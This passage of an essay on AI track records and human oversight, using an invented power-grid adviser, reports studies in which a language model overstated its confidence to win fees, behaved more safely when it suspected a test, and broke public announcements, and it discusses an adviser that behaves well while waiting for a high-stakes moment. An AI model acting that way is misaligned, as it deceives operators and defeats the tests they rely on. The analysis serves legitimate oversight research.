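In their model, a user faces a series of tasks. She can do each one herself, which takes effort but always succeeds, or pay an agent a smaller fee to attempt it. The agent keeps the fee even if it fails. It knows whether its chance of success on the task is high or low, and it reports one or the other. If success is worth 10 to the user, her own effort costs 5 and the fee is 1, she should delegate whenever the chance of success is above 60 per cent. She doesn't know whether the agent is capable, or whether it is honest or strategic (caring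 only about its fees), and she sees its performance only on tasks she delegates.

Arghal and colleagues prove that honest reporting by a strategic agent is not an equilibrium of the two-round game. In an equilibrium, neither side would gain by changing its behaviour alone. If the user believed every report, she would blame bad luck whenever the agent claimed high confidence and then failed. A strategic agent could therefore claim high confidence on a hard task, collect the fee and keep its reputation, so it would not stay honest.

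A good reputation can give a strategic agent more reason to exaggerate its confidence. If its reputation would survive a failure, the agent claims high confidence on every hard task, however much it values the future. If one failure would cost it the user's trust, a patient agent exaggerates only some of the time, but more often the more the user trusts it. An adviser with 10,000 clean recommendations is closer to the first case, because its operators would probably excuse one bad plan. Strategic agents can also gain by understating their confidence, but only if the user believes that honest agents are a minority.

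Arghal and colleagues tested whether a language model would behave like this by putting one in the agent's role. They told it its true chance of success on each task, so it could not exaggerate out of ignorance. Across 100 combinations, they varied how much the user trusted its honesty and ability, and how much the current fee counted compared with later ones. The model claimed high confidence on 56 per cent of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. It rarely understated its chances, reporting high confidence on 98 per cent of the easy tasks.

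The result most relevant to crises is that the model expressed false confidence more often once the current fee mattered enough relative to the future. The rate rose by 12 percentage points where one failure would have lost the user's trust, and by 16 points where it would not. An emergency similarly makes the present matter more relative to the future, but the experiment did not test a sudden rise in stakes, because the fee itself never changed.

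The model exaggerated less often than the theory predicts, doing so 72 per cent of the time in cases where the only equilibrium was to exaggerate on every hard task. Its choices nearly always matched its stated expected payoffs, but it predicted that a confident report would win the task only 68 per cent of the time, when the user would always have delegated. A model that predicted the user's behaviour more accurately might exaggerate more.

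Arghal and colleagues also calculated that a user who took the agent's reports at face value would lose 68 per cent of what she could have gained by delegating to an honest agent. She would still suffer 71 per cent of that loss even if she knew exactly how the agent distorts its reports, because she could not tell easy tasks from hard ones when the agent reports high confidence on both. The loss is smaller when agents are more able, but it does not disappear. If every agent is strategic, the trusting user loses 36 per cent of the possible gains when all of them are able and 562 per cent when none are, which leaves her far worse off than with no agent.

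These losses were calculated for an idealised user, not measured in people. The experiment also gave the model a role in which fees were its payoff, so it doesn't show that a grid adviser would have such a motive. But Arghal and colleagues point out that training on human feedback can produce the motive without anyone designing it deliberately. A power company that rewarded its adviser for every accepted recommendation would create a similar incentive, and operators are more likely to accept a plan that sounds certain.

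### Whether models behave differently when tested

A company could try to use drills to expose an adviser that is waiting for an emergency to betray it. In the trust game, betrayal in a drill gains the agent nothing and exposes it. If nine out of ten apparent emergencies were drills and an agent with x = 12 couldn't tell which, betrayal in an apparent emergency would gain it 1.2 on average, no more than on an ordinary day, so it would have no reason to wait. If it could tell, it would behave well in every drill and wait for a real emergency. The value of drills therefore depends on whether models recognise tests and act differently in them.

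DeepSeek V4.1 Flash may behave more safely when it suspects it is being tested. In the SayDo tests, it acted unsafely in 24 per cent of hazardous tasks when it suspected a test and 39 per cent when it did not. Suppose a model with those rates suspected 60 per cent of its tests but never suspected a test in real use. It would act unsafely in 30 per cent of hazardous tasks during testing and 39 per cent in real use. Researchers would have to vary the model's suspicion while keeping the task the same to find out whether suspicion causes the difference.

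The second part of Arghal and colleagues' study comes closer to that kind of control, though it varies incentives rather than suspicion. They gave the model multiple-choice mathematics questions and asked for its confidence, first directly and then inside the game. When asked directly, the model had an average confidence of 82 per cent, but only 73 per cent of its answers were correct. In the game, the gap between confidence and accuracy grew from about 10 percentage points to 19. Among answers given with at least 90 per cent confidence, 87 per cent were correct when the model was asked directly and 74 per cent in the game. Engineers who checked an adviser's calibration with neutral questions would therefore overestimate its reliability in situations where it gains from an operator accepting its advice.

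Drills for a new kind of emergency may be the hardest to disguise, because high stakes alone can make a model more likely to treat a situation as a test, and engineers have no real case to copy.

If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, it may only have learned that questions of a certain style call for caution, without any plan to exploit the trust it earns. The trust game requires an agent that holds back because it expects to gain later. The evidence that models do this is much weaker than the evidence that they behave differently in tests and in real use.

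### Failures that need no strategy

The obvious objection is that AI systems fail for simpler reasons than strategic deception. Neither Waymo's stalled taxis nor OpenAI's flattering version of GPT-4o had been feigning good behaviour, and none of the studies described here shows a deployed system building a good record in order to exploit it.

That ought to affect how the hypothetical company spends its time. Its engineers cautiously estimated a chance of about 5 per cent that an ordinary design fault would cause harm in the sixth emergency. If they put the chance that the adviser was waiting at one in 1,000, and assumed that a waiting adviser would certainly do harm in this emergency, that would add only 0.1 percentage points to the risk. The two risks would be equal only if they thought one adviser in 20 was waiting. But a waiting adviser would choose the emergency in which it had most to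 gain, and copies of it at neighbouring companies might choose the same one.

A second objection is that the theory gives every agent a fixed x, and a language model may have nothing so stable. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, had groups of five AI agents play six games for ten rounds each. In every round an agent wrote a private plan, announced publicly what it would do, and then acted. How often it broke its word depended heavily on the game:

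| Model | Lowest rate of broken announcements | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 61.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.3% | 96.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.2% | 98.6% |

These models would be hard to sort into honest and dishonest types. Some of the broken announcements were harmless. In a game about sharing a restaurant bill, Llama's agents kept announcing that they would order the expensive meal and then ordered the cheap one, which left them all better off. Behaviour also changed within games. Claude's agents broke every announcement in the first round of the restaurant game and only 6 per cent in the second.

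The objection weakens the idea of a patient schemer, but it doesn't make the track record a reliable guide to behaviour in a different situation. Claude's agents kept their word in all 1,000 observations of a game in which each player's reward depends on the lowest effort anyone makes. By the rule of three, that record would put the rate of broken promises below 0.3 per cent. In another game, where one player must bear a cost or everybody loses, the same model broke its word 61.9 per cent of the time. The 1,000 observations weren't independent, but no correction for that would have predicted the second figure from the first.

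Shi and colleagues found that in the conditions where agents broke their word most often, more than 90 per cent of the broken announcements were premeditated, meaning that the agent had said in its private plan that it would break its word. They acknowledge that a written plan may not reflect how the model reached its decision. Each plan also covers only one round, whereas the adviser in the trust game would have to keep to its plan for months.

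Monthly retraining makes waiting less worthwhile. Suppose each retraining has an even chance of removing the aim that gives an adviser a reason to wait. An adviser with that aim would then value a payoff next month at 45 per cent of the same payoff today, down from 90 per cent. Waiting would be worthwhile only if the chance of a crisis were above 11.5 per cent a month, up from 0.2 per cent. On the invented grid, where the chance of an emergency is 20 per cent a month, the adviser would still wait if every emergency offered full stakes. If only one in four did, the chance would fall to 5 per cent and it would not wait. Frequent retraining therefore gives some protection against an adviser that behaves well while waiting for higher stakes, though a new version trained on similar data may well end up with the same aim.

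Selection can also produce the same misleading record even if no system has aims or is waiting to misbehave. Each month the company's engineers test a new version and install it only if it behaves well, so a version whose flaw shows up only in a real emergency will pass. Over time, the company installs a series of advisers that all do well under the conditions the engineers know how to create, and the operator may be the first person to see one of them outside those conditions.

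## How repeated success changes human trust and checking

The operator in the invented grid example has watched the adviser make 10,000 harmless recommendations, so she probably trusts it more than she did two years ago and checks its plans less closely. Human-factors researchers call such a decline in checking complacency, though it can be a sensible use of time. Suppose a proper check takes two minutes and catches four out of five faulty plans. If 1 per cent of plans are faulty, she spends about four hours checking for every fault she catches. If later versions of the adviser cut the share of faulty plans to 0.1 per cent, she spends about 42 hours. In a crisis in which 10 per cent of plans are faulty, she would need only 25 minutes per fault, but by then she may be out of the habit of checking.

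### A formula for trust

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, treat trust as a number between 0 and 1 that a person revises each time a machine succeeds or fails. Their prediction of that number is

trust = α ÷ (α + β).

Each success adds a fixed amount to α, and each failure adds a fixed amount to β. The starting values of α and β reflect what the person thought of the machine beforehand. The starting values and the amounts added differ from person to person. For most people in Guo and Yang's data, a failure added more to β than a success added to α.

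For example, suppose α and β both start at 2, a success adds 1 to α and a failure adds 5 to β. (These values are illustrative, not Guo and Yang's estimates.) Trust begins at 50 per cent. After 100 successes it is 102 ÷ 104, or 98 per cent. One failure then raises β from 2 to 7, and trust falls to 102 ÷ 109, or about 94 per cent. The machine would need another 255 successes to return trust to its level before the failure.

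| Successes so far | Trust | After one failure | After five failures in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 22% | 7% |
| 10 | 86% | 63% | 31% |
| 100 | 98% | 94% | 79% |
| 1,000 | 99.8% | 99.3% | 97.4% |
| 10,000 | 99.98% | 99.93% | 99.7% |

Although a failure counts five times as much as a success, a single failure late in a long record hardly matters. If the operator's trust followed this formula, the adviser would have to fail 222 times in a row to bring it below 90 per cent. The same weights would make her too sceptical of a machine that fails often. Her trust in a machine that succeeds nine times out of ten would settle at 64 per cent.

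A few failures after 10,000 successes barely change the overall failure rate, so it is reasonable to discount them if the machine never changes, but a mistake if engineers retrain it every month. Five failures in a row just after an update almost certainly mean that the new version is broken, however well earlier versions performed. Guo and Yang assume that the machine's ability stays constant, which they list as a limitation. An operator could instead halve the weight of her past evidence at each retraining. With 400 recommendations a month, she would never count more than about 800 successes, and five failures would cut her trust from 99.8 to 96.7 per cent. That is a bigger drop than she would get without the halving, but still far too small if the new version is broken.

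Guo and Yang tested the formula on data from 39 people who steered four simulated drones while looking for threats in the drones' pictures. An automatic detector with a reliability of 70, 80 or 90 per cent helped them, and they rated their trust after each of 100 trials. The formula's predictions were typically off by 0.07 on the scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.10 and 0.14 for two older models. The detector failed often and the experiment lasted only about an hour, so the last two rows of the table apply the formula well beyond the conditions the experiment covered.

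Guo and Yang's predictions also relied on each person's own ratings, which they fed into the formula first for ten trials in a row and then every tenth trial. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tried to estimate people's trust in an AI assistant solely from their past interactions with it. The best of their five methods reached a correlation of only 0.51 with the trust that people reported. A power company therefore can't determine its operators' trust from the adviser's logs alone. Two operators with the same experience may also trust the adviser differently. Most of Guo and Yang's participants roughly followed the formula, but some people's trust rose and fell throughout, and four almost always reported very low trust however well the detector did.

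### The timing and seriousness of errors

The formula counts successes and failures without regard to their order. With the values above, 13 successes and one failure give a trust of 68 per cent whether the failure comes first or last. The formula also treats all failures as equally serious. Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, tested whether people also ignore the order and seriousness of failures.

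Researchers asked 364 people online to play either a military operator looking for security risks or a social media moderator protecting children. Each person saw an AI system classify 14 images. The system made no mistakes for some people and one mistake for the others, flagging a harmless image as dangerous. The mistake came first, last or at a random point, and was either severe or minor, based on earlier ratings from a separate group. At the end, each person rated their trust in the system out of 5.

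Average trust was 3.03 among people assigned to the severe-mistake condition and 3.27 among those assigned to the minor-mistake condition. It was lowest, at 2.72, when a severe mistake came last. A minor mistake in the same position left trust at 3.35, so timing alone doesn't explain the low score. One participant said the system "'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one."

The evidence on the timing of mistakes is weaker than the evidence on their seriousness. When Freel and colleagues compared pairs of groups, they found significant differences only in the military setting, between people who saw a severe mistake last and people who saw a minor mistake or none. They list no significant difference between people who saw a severe mistake last and people who saw an equally severe one earlier, the comparison that would isolate timing. When they left out the groups that saw no mistakes,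 the combined effect of timing and severity was no longer significant. Earlier research with robots also conflicts, with one study finding late failures more damaging and another finding severe early ones worse. In Freel and colleagues' study, participants gave their rating straight after the last image, so those who saw a severe mistake last had no chance to get over it.

For the grid operator, the seriousness of errors probably matters more than their order. She has seen no harmful recommendations, and any small faults she has seen may have led her to think the adviser's mistakes are tolerable. One blackout could quickly change her mind and lead her to reject sound advice for months, or it might change surprisingly little. Freel and colleagues mention an experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues in which people kept relying on an automated engine monitor even after a simulated catastrophic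 failure. A person may report less trust and still rely on the monitor as before, particularly if watching the engine herself would leave her no time for anything else.

All the mistakes in Freel and colleagues' experiment were false alarms, equivalent to recommending a power cut on the grid when none is needed. Failing to recommend a necessary cut in time may affect trust differently, but Freel and colleagues deliberately left that question for later work.

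### What high trust does to a decision

More trust is only a problem if it leads people to accept bad advice. Srinivasan and Thomason looked for this effect in 20 doctors, who each diagnosed a series of 30 artificial patients. For each patient, the doctor chose one of four diagnoses, saw a simulated AI assistant's diagnosis and stated confidence, and then made a final choice. After learning the correct answer, the doctor rated their trust in the assistant from 0 to 10. The assistant was right in about 71 per cent of cases, slightly less often than the doctors on their own.

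Srinivasan and Thomason counted only the cases in which a doctor had at first disagreed with the assistant. When doctors' trust was high, they gave up their own answer for the assistant's misdiagnosis 26 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent when their trust was lower. But doctors with low trust also rejected 68 per cent of the assistant's correct diagnoses, compared with 40 per cent for other doctors. A hospital that simply made its doctors more suspicious would therefore lead them to accept fewer misdiagnoses but reject more correct diagnoses.

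The 26 and 8 per cent figures are based on few cases. Twenty doctors saw 600 cases in total, the assistant was wrong in perhaps 170, and in some of those the doctor had independently made the same mistake. The researchers also did not assign doctors a level of trust. Doctors who were unsure of themselves may have both trusted the assistant more and deferred to it more easily, in which case trust would not be the cause.

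Srinivasan and Thomason have some evidence that inattention is part of the explanation. In another of their experiments, people without medical training answered science questions with an assistant's help. Whenever their trust was high, they had to wait ten seconds after seeing the advice before they could answer. These participants relied on the assistant more appropriately and gave more correct answers than people who didn't have to wait. The pause gave them no new information, so some of them must already have been able to spot the wrong advice.

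Both experiments probably overstate how well an operator in the control room would check the adviser's plan. The participants had to commit to an answer before they saw the assistant's, which gave them something to compare it with. An operator who reads the adviser's plan first may never form one of her own. The assistants were also wrong so often that participants were constantly reminded to be careful, whereas the operator has had hardly any such reminders from her adviser.

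### Fewer faults, fewer catches

Improving a system can make people supervise it less well, which can offset the benefit of the improvement. Suppose the hypothetical adviser's early versions produced faulty plans in 1 per cent of routine cases, and the operator caught 80 per cent of them. The ones she missed wasted some money but harmed nobody. Later versions cut this rate to 0.1 per cent, but as she got used to good plans, she caught only 30 per cent of the faulty ones. In a crisis, 10 per cent of plans are faulty with both the early and later versions.

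| | Early versions | Later versions |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty plans in routine work | 1% | 0.1% |
| Share of faulty plans that the operator catches | 80% | 30% |
| Uncaught faulty plans in routine work | 0.2% | 0.07% |
| Uncaught faulty plans in a crisis | 2% | 7% |

On ordinary days, the change makes the adviser and its supervision jointly safer. Out of 10,000 recommendations, about seven faulty plans now get past the operator, down from 20, and anyone who reviews the logs will see this improvement. But in a crisis, a faulty plan is three and a half times as likely to get through as before.

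The operator also has far less practice at finding faults. She caught 80 in 10,000 recommendations with the early versions, or about one every ten days, but catches only three in 10,000 with the later versions, or one every eight months.

Whether the improvement is good overall depends on how much worse an uncaught fault is in an emergency than in routine work. If five of the 10,000 recommendations concern emergencies, the expected number of uncaught emergency faults rises from 0.1 to 0.35, while the number of uncaught routine faults falls by 13. The improvement therefore does more harm than good if an uncaught emergency fault is more than about 52 times as bad as a routine one. On this grid, an emergency fault is easily that much worse, because routine faults only waste money. In a hospital where routine faults also injure people, the improvement might be well worth the loss of vigilance.

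The example assumes that the later versions are no better in a crisis than the early ones. If they produced faulty plans in fewer than 2.9 per cent of crisis cases, fewer faulty plans would get past the operator than before, even if the operator caught only 30 per cent of them. Engineers may well hope for this, because the changes that remove routine faults could also remove some crisis faults, but they can't tell from the routine record whether that has happened.

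The fall from 80 to 30 per cent in the share of faults caught is invented, and none of the studies described here measures how that share changes over years of good performance. But the size of the effect is not outlandish. The share of faulty plans that get through rises from 20 to 70 per cent in the example, a factor of 3.5. In Srinivasan and Thomason's study, doctors accepted 3.25 times as large a share of misdiagnoses when trust was high. If the operator missed faults at the doctors' two rates, the share of plans with uncaught faults would fall from 0.08 to 0.026 per cent in routine work and rise from 0.8 to 2.6 per cent in a crisis.

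### How experienced users supervise Claude Code

The best large-scale data on how supervision changes with experience come from programmers using Claude Code, which by default asks for permission before each action. Users can turn these requests off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions did so in about 20 per cent of sessions, while people with about 750 did so in more than 40 per cent.

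Users also interrupted the tool more over the same range of experience. Those with around ten sessions interrupted it in about 5 per cent of turns, and more experienced users in about 9 per cent. A turn runs from when the tool starts working to when it stops.

Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change in how people supervise the tool. New users approve each action beforehand, so they rarely need to step in halfway through. Experienced users let the tool run, watch it, and stop it when something goes wrong. They may also have a better sense of when to step in. On this reading, experienced users direct their attention better, and requiring them to approve every action would slow them down without making anyone safer, because people who approve actions constantly can easily miss the one that matters.

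The same figures fit a loss of vigilance. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even experienced users let more than 90 per cent of turns run without interrupting. Once they have stopped approving each action, nobody checks most actions before they happen. The rise in interruptions may not mean that anyone is watching more closely. Suppose users at every level of experience interrupted 21 per cent of turns when the tool ran without asking, and 0.8 per cent when it asked first. If the share of sessions without approval rose from 20 to 40 per cent, the overall interruption rate would rise from about 5 to 9 per cent, although nobody had become more attentive in either kind of session.

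Anthropic acknowledges other explanations. Experienced users may set harder tasks, which need more correction, and new users may keep the approval requirement only because it is the default. People who reach 750 sessions liked the tool enough to keep using it, and may have been more trusting from the start.

Choosing between the two readings requires knowing what share of the tool's mistakes users catch, which Anthropic doesn't report. Its breakdown of why people interrupt provides partial evidence. About 32 per cent of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction. Another 17 per cent came because the tool was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7 per cent because the user already had enough help to carry on alone. If those shares are the same for all users, interruptions that add context or correct something rise from about 1.6 to 2.9 per cent of turns. This gives some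 support to Anthropic's reading, but it doesn't show how many mistakes users missed.

Two other results in the study are less comforting. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the tool's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. People may have sensibly stepped in less because less went wrong, but the same pattern would also appear in the early stages of the invented example above. In software that other companies built on Anthropic's models, people were involved in some way in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent on the most complex. Anthropic used its own model to make these estimates and regards them as upper limits. Each step of a complex task is harder to supervise, as Anthropic notes, but a complex task also gives a system more ways to go wrong.

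Claude Code partly makes up for this by stopping to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, it did so more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. This helps when the tool is unsure, but not when it is confidently wrong. Requests for help can also cause problems when many copies of a system make them at once, as happened during the San Francisco power cut.

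Programmers also have advantages that the grid operator lacks. They can run the code and see whether it works before anyone depends on it. Anthropic warns that supervision may change more slowly or differently where checking a result takes as much expertise as producing it. Only 0.8 per cent of the actions taken with Anthropic's models appeared to be irreversible, whereas the operator cannot undo a power cut. Programmers also get plenty of practice. According to a later Anthropic report, Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. The operator spends as long with her adviser but has had an emergency only once every five months.

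### Losing the skill to check

A complacent operator can still judge a plan if something prompts her to look, but paying attention won't be enough if she has lost the skill to judge it. The most direct evidence of such skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and AI software can mark possible growths on the screen.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence of lost skill. In that study, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland did without AI, in the three months before the centres introduced the software and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of 795 procedures before the introduction and 22.4 per cent of 648 after it. The drop of six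 percentage points has a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

The study's design leaves room for other explanations. It was retrospective and did not assign doctors or patients at random. Once the software was available, the patients examined without it may have differed from earlier patients, for instance by being less likely to have adenomas. The season could also have affected detection. The researchers adjusted for some differences and still found lower detection after the software arrived, but they could adjust only for what the records contained. Three months is also a short time for experts to lose a skill. The doctors might have kept their skill but got into the habit of looking less carefully when they worked without the software.

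A newer study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without the software, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted how often a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. This measure is rougher than the Polish study's but doesn't require a laboratory test.

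| Colonoscopies with such a polyp | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it, but afterwards neither group did significantly better or worse than at the beginning. The apparent lasting gain in the 36.3 per cent figure almost disappeared once Pedersen and colleagues allowed for differences between doctors and patients. Three of the inexperienced doctors, all of whom had found relatively few polyps from the start, did only 14, 17 and 25 colonoscopies in the last phase. Pedersen and colleagues had expected the doctors to learn from the software, but found no sign of this.

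The Norwegian study deserves more weight because it is prospective and larger, and it followed the same doctors through every phase. But it doesn't rule out a loss of skill, since the experienced doctors' results are compatible with anything from a modest improvement to a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent, which is close to what Budzyń and colleagues found in Poland. The software also gave those doctors no measurable help, so they may never have depended on it. They also knew that the researchers were counting what they found, which may have kept them alert in the last phase.

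Neither study closely resembles the grid operator's situation. A doctor who uses the software still steers the camera and looks at the screen, so she still practises most of the skill. The operator now reads the adviser's plans instead of working out her own. She seems more likely to lose her ability than the doctors were, but this is a guess based on the differences between the jobs, and no experiment described here tests it.

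It makes a large difference whether she has lost attention or skill. In the example above, she caught 80 per cent of faulty plans at first and 30 per cent later. Suppose that at first she checked every plan and recognised 80 per cent of the faults. There are several ways to get from there to 30 per cent. If an emergency makes her check every plan again, they lead to very different results:

| What changed | Plans she checks in routine work | Faults she recognises when she checks | Uncaught faulty plans in a crisis |
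|---|---|---|---|
| Only her attention | 37.5% | 80% | 2% |
| Attention and skill | 50% | 60% | 4% |
| Only her skill | 100% | 30% | 7% |

If her attention is all that has lapsed, an emergency that fully restores it also restores the original level of protection. The 7 per cent figure applies if her habit of not checking persists into the emergency, or if she checks but no longer knows what to look for. With four minutes and a city at risk, she may become more attentive or less, depending on how she responds to stress. The company can't tell from its ordinary logs which row applies, because all three look the same on ordinary days. To find out before an emergency, it would have to run drills or plant faults.

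## How people rely on machines under stress

An emergency might make the grid operator check the adviser's plan closely, or it might make her accept the first plan she sees. Researchers find it hard to tell which is more likely, because they can't ethically put people in real danger. The best-known study used artificial smoke and a robot that offered to lead people out of a building. Everyone in the main experiment followed the robot, including people who had watched it lose its way a few minutes earlier. But in computer simulations of an evacuation, about half of the people who had seen a robot fail refused its help the second time.

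### Noticing, judging, finding an alternative and acting

The operator in the hypothetical control room has to notice that something is wrong, judge the adviser's plan, find an alternative in case the plan is bad, and act. Stress can interfere with any of these steps.

People are often slow to accept that an emergency has begun. Wagner's 2021 review, *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, mentions people who were still at their desks six hours after the evacuation of the World Trade Center began in 1993. A machine that gets people moving can therefore save lives. The grid adviser may also detect a failure before the operator does, but then her first idea of the problem comes from the adviser. If that description is wrong, she may still use it to judge the adviser's plan.

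Researchers disagree about how well people judge advice in an emergency. Wagner describes evacuees as tense, confused and inattentive, and says they tend to react to a robot without considering how well it performs. *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies* (2020) notes that, contrary to common belief, people tend to form crowds and follow them in a calm and orderly way. Both could be right, because a person who calmly follows a crowd or a robot may not have considered whether it is going the right way.

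People seem to depend heavily on what they can see when they look for an alternative. Robinette and Howard's *Trust in Emergency Evacuation Robots* describes an experiment by Benthorn in which volunteers had to leave an IKEA store as quickly as possible. They preferred to leave through the front of the store, even when closed exit doors were nearby. They were more likely to use an exit door, whatever its distance, if it was open and they could see outdoors. The grid operator's screen shows her only one plan, so she may be less likely to consider others.

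She can accept the plan by pressing a button, but if she rejects it, she has to work out another. Suppose a proper check takes two minutes, as in the earlier example, and working out her own plan takes three. She can't do both in four minutes, and a single phone call from a power station would leave her even less time.

Checking an AI adviser's plan may help a person little if she has no alternative. Suppose a sound plan does 10 points of harm, a faulty plan 100, her own plan, if she has one, 30, and refusing to act 80. In a crisis, 10 per cent of the adviser's plans are faulty. By checking, she catches 80 per cent of the faulty plans but also rejects 5 per cent of the sound ones.

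| | Harm avoided by catching faulty plans | Harm added by rejecting sound plans |
|---|---|---|
| She has no alternative | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| She has her own plan ready | 5.6 | 0.9 |

When an operator has no alternative to the system's plan, checking it does more harm than good on average, and she would do better to accept every plan. So an operator who accepts a plan without checking it isn't necessarily careless or frightened. The company could help her more by preparing a fallback plan in advance than by telling her to be vigilant.

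### The staged fire

Paul Robinette and four colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology reported the smoke experiment in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016). They didn't tell the volunteers, most of them college students, that the experiment was about emergencies. Each volunteer followed a robot marked "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room, then filled in a survey and read an article. A hidden researcher controlled the robot. For half of the 26 people in the main experiment, it went straight to the room. For the other half, it performed badly. According to Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016), it went into the wrong room and circled twice.

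While the volunteer was reading with the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. The volunteer opened the door and saw the smoke and the robot, now lit with red lights. Its white arms pointed towards an exit at the back of the building, away from the doorway with exit signs that the volunteer had come in through. All 26 volunteers followed the robot.

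The researchers then tried to find out what would make people stop following the robot. In some of the follow-up tests, the robot stopped on the way to the conference room and an experimenter told the volunteer that it had broken down. Wagner's slides, *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*, list three new conditions, a robot that had broken down, one that could not move, and one that gave wrong guidance. The last two had five and six participants, respectively, which leaves five of the study's 42 participants for the broken robot.

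Robinette gave a count for all 42 in R&D World's *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016). Subtracting the main experiment from his totals gives the results of the follow-up tests:

| Condition | People | Followed the robot | Waited beside it | Left by the marked exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good guidance beforehand | 13 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Bad guidance beforehand | 13 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
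| The three follow-up conditions together | 16 | 11 | 2 | 3 |

*Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon* (2018), a later account by three of the researchers, Wagner, Robinette and Howard, gives a count that differs by one person. It reports that 27 of the 29 people who had seen the robot fail either followed it or stood by it, so two did neither.

Mistakes the robot made during the emergency itself did stop some people from following it. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* quotes the researchers as saying they found no other way to stop people. Even then, some went where the robot pointed, towards a dark room blocked by furniture. This suggests that an absurd plan might make the grid operator hesitate, but a plausible wrong one probably would not, even if the adviser had made a bad mistake that afternoon.

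### Why people followed

Most participants said they had noticed the robot's earlier mistake. When asked whether they trusted it, 81 per cent said that following it meant they did. Wagner and colleagues suspect that these people worked out their answer afterwards from what they had done, so the figure may be weak evidence of what they were thinking when they opened the door.

Many people had not noticed the exit sign and had looked almost entirely at the robot. Wagner and colleagues therefore question whether trust was involved, because they define trust as requiring a person to know that there is another choice. They suggest that stress may narrow people's attention to the most obvious route, which here was the one the robot pointed to. This would explain why the robot's earlier mistakes made no difference, since people who saw only one route had no reason to consider its record. But the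 researchers did not measure stress hormones or track where people looked, and they describe the idea as one possibility among several.

Another explanation is that the robot became an authority figure. The experimenters told participants at the start to follow it and never withdrew that instruction, so some may have thought that following it was still part of their task. The researchers suggested that participants might have followed it out of politeness or to complete the experiment. A similar problem can arise in a control room, where an operator whose employer has told her for years to use the adviser may feel that she needs a better reason to reject its plan than to accept it.

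The danger was also not very convincing. Some participants said they saw and smelled the smoke but did not feel in immediate danger, and others treated it as part of the experiment. According to Wagner's slides, participants rated the fire low for realism. This makes the result weaker evidence of how terrified people behave, although participants who found the fire realistic also followed the robot.

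Following the robot was arguably sensible, too. The smoke was in the hallway people had come in through, so the robot was directing them away from the apparent fire. A robot that had taken a roundabout route to a conference room might still be able to direct people to a back door. The dark room is better evidence of overtrust because people could see that something was wrong, but only six people faced that choice.

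The main experiment had only 13 people in each group. Even if all 13 follow a robot that has performed badly, as many as 21 per cent of people in general might refuse, by the same calculation that gives the bound for a clean safety record. But the experiment was large enough to rule out a very big effect. If the robot's earlier mistakes had made half of all people refuse, the chance of all 13 following it would have been about one in 8,000.

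### When one failure was enough

About half of participants refused in an online version of the problem. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017), in *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, asked people to find their way out of two virtual mazes. Before each maze, participants chose whether to use a guide robot. An efficient robot led them to the exit in about 30 seconds. A bad one either took about 90 seconds or stopped in a corner with no exit in sight. The robot always behaved the same way in both mazes, but participants did not know that.

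In one experiment, participants could earn a $1 bonus that began to shrink after 30 seconds. In the other, the researchers told participants that they were in an emergency and would survive only if they found the exit in time. The table compares people who had used the robot in the first maze with those in the staged fire.

| | Relied on the robot after good guidance | Relied on it after bad guidance |
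|---|---|---|
| Maze with a bonus | 25 of 30 | 42 of 60 |
| Maze with a pretended emergency | 29 of 30 | about half of 60 |
| Staged fire | 13 of 13 | 13 of 13 |

In the bonus maze, people often used a robot they said they did not trust. Only 24 of the 60 who had seen it fail reported trusting it, but 42 used it again. Some thought a bad guide was better than none, and others were curious. In the simulated emergency, people's actions matched their stated trust much more closely. If the maze results applied to the control room, the operator would be quick to drop the adviser after a serious mistake, particularly when lives were at risk.

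The maze experiments differ from the simulated emergency with smoke in several ways. In the mazes, the only simulated physical danger was to a character on a screen, not to the participants. In the simulated emergency, at least 13 of the roughly 30 people who stayed with a bad robot mentioned curiosity. A robot that is physically present may also have more influence. Wagner and colleagues describe an experiment by Bainbridge and others in which people threw books in the rubbish when a robot in the room told them to, but not when the same instruction came over a video link.

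Whether people are asked if they want the robot's help may matter most. In the maze, a screen asked them, so everyone knew they could go without it. In the staged fire, nobody asked, and people opened a door to find smoke and a robot pointing. The researchers also ran a version in which a robot got lost while leading people through a virtual office, and an unexpected emergency followed. The robot then offered to guide them out, and its earlier mistake again greatly reduced the number who accepted. Surprise alone therefore does not explain why people in the staged fire ignored the robot's record. Not being asked might explain it, but so might the smoke or the presence of a real machine, and none of these experiments separates those factors.

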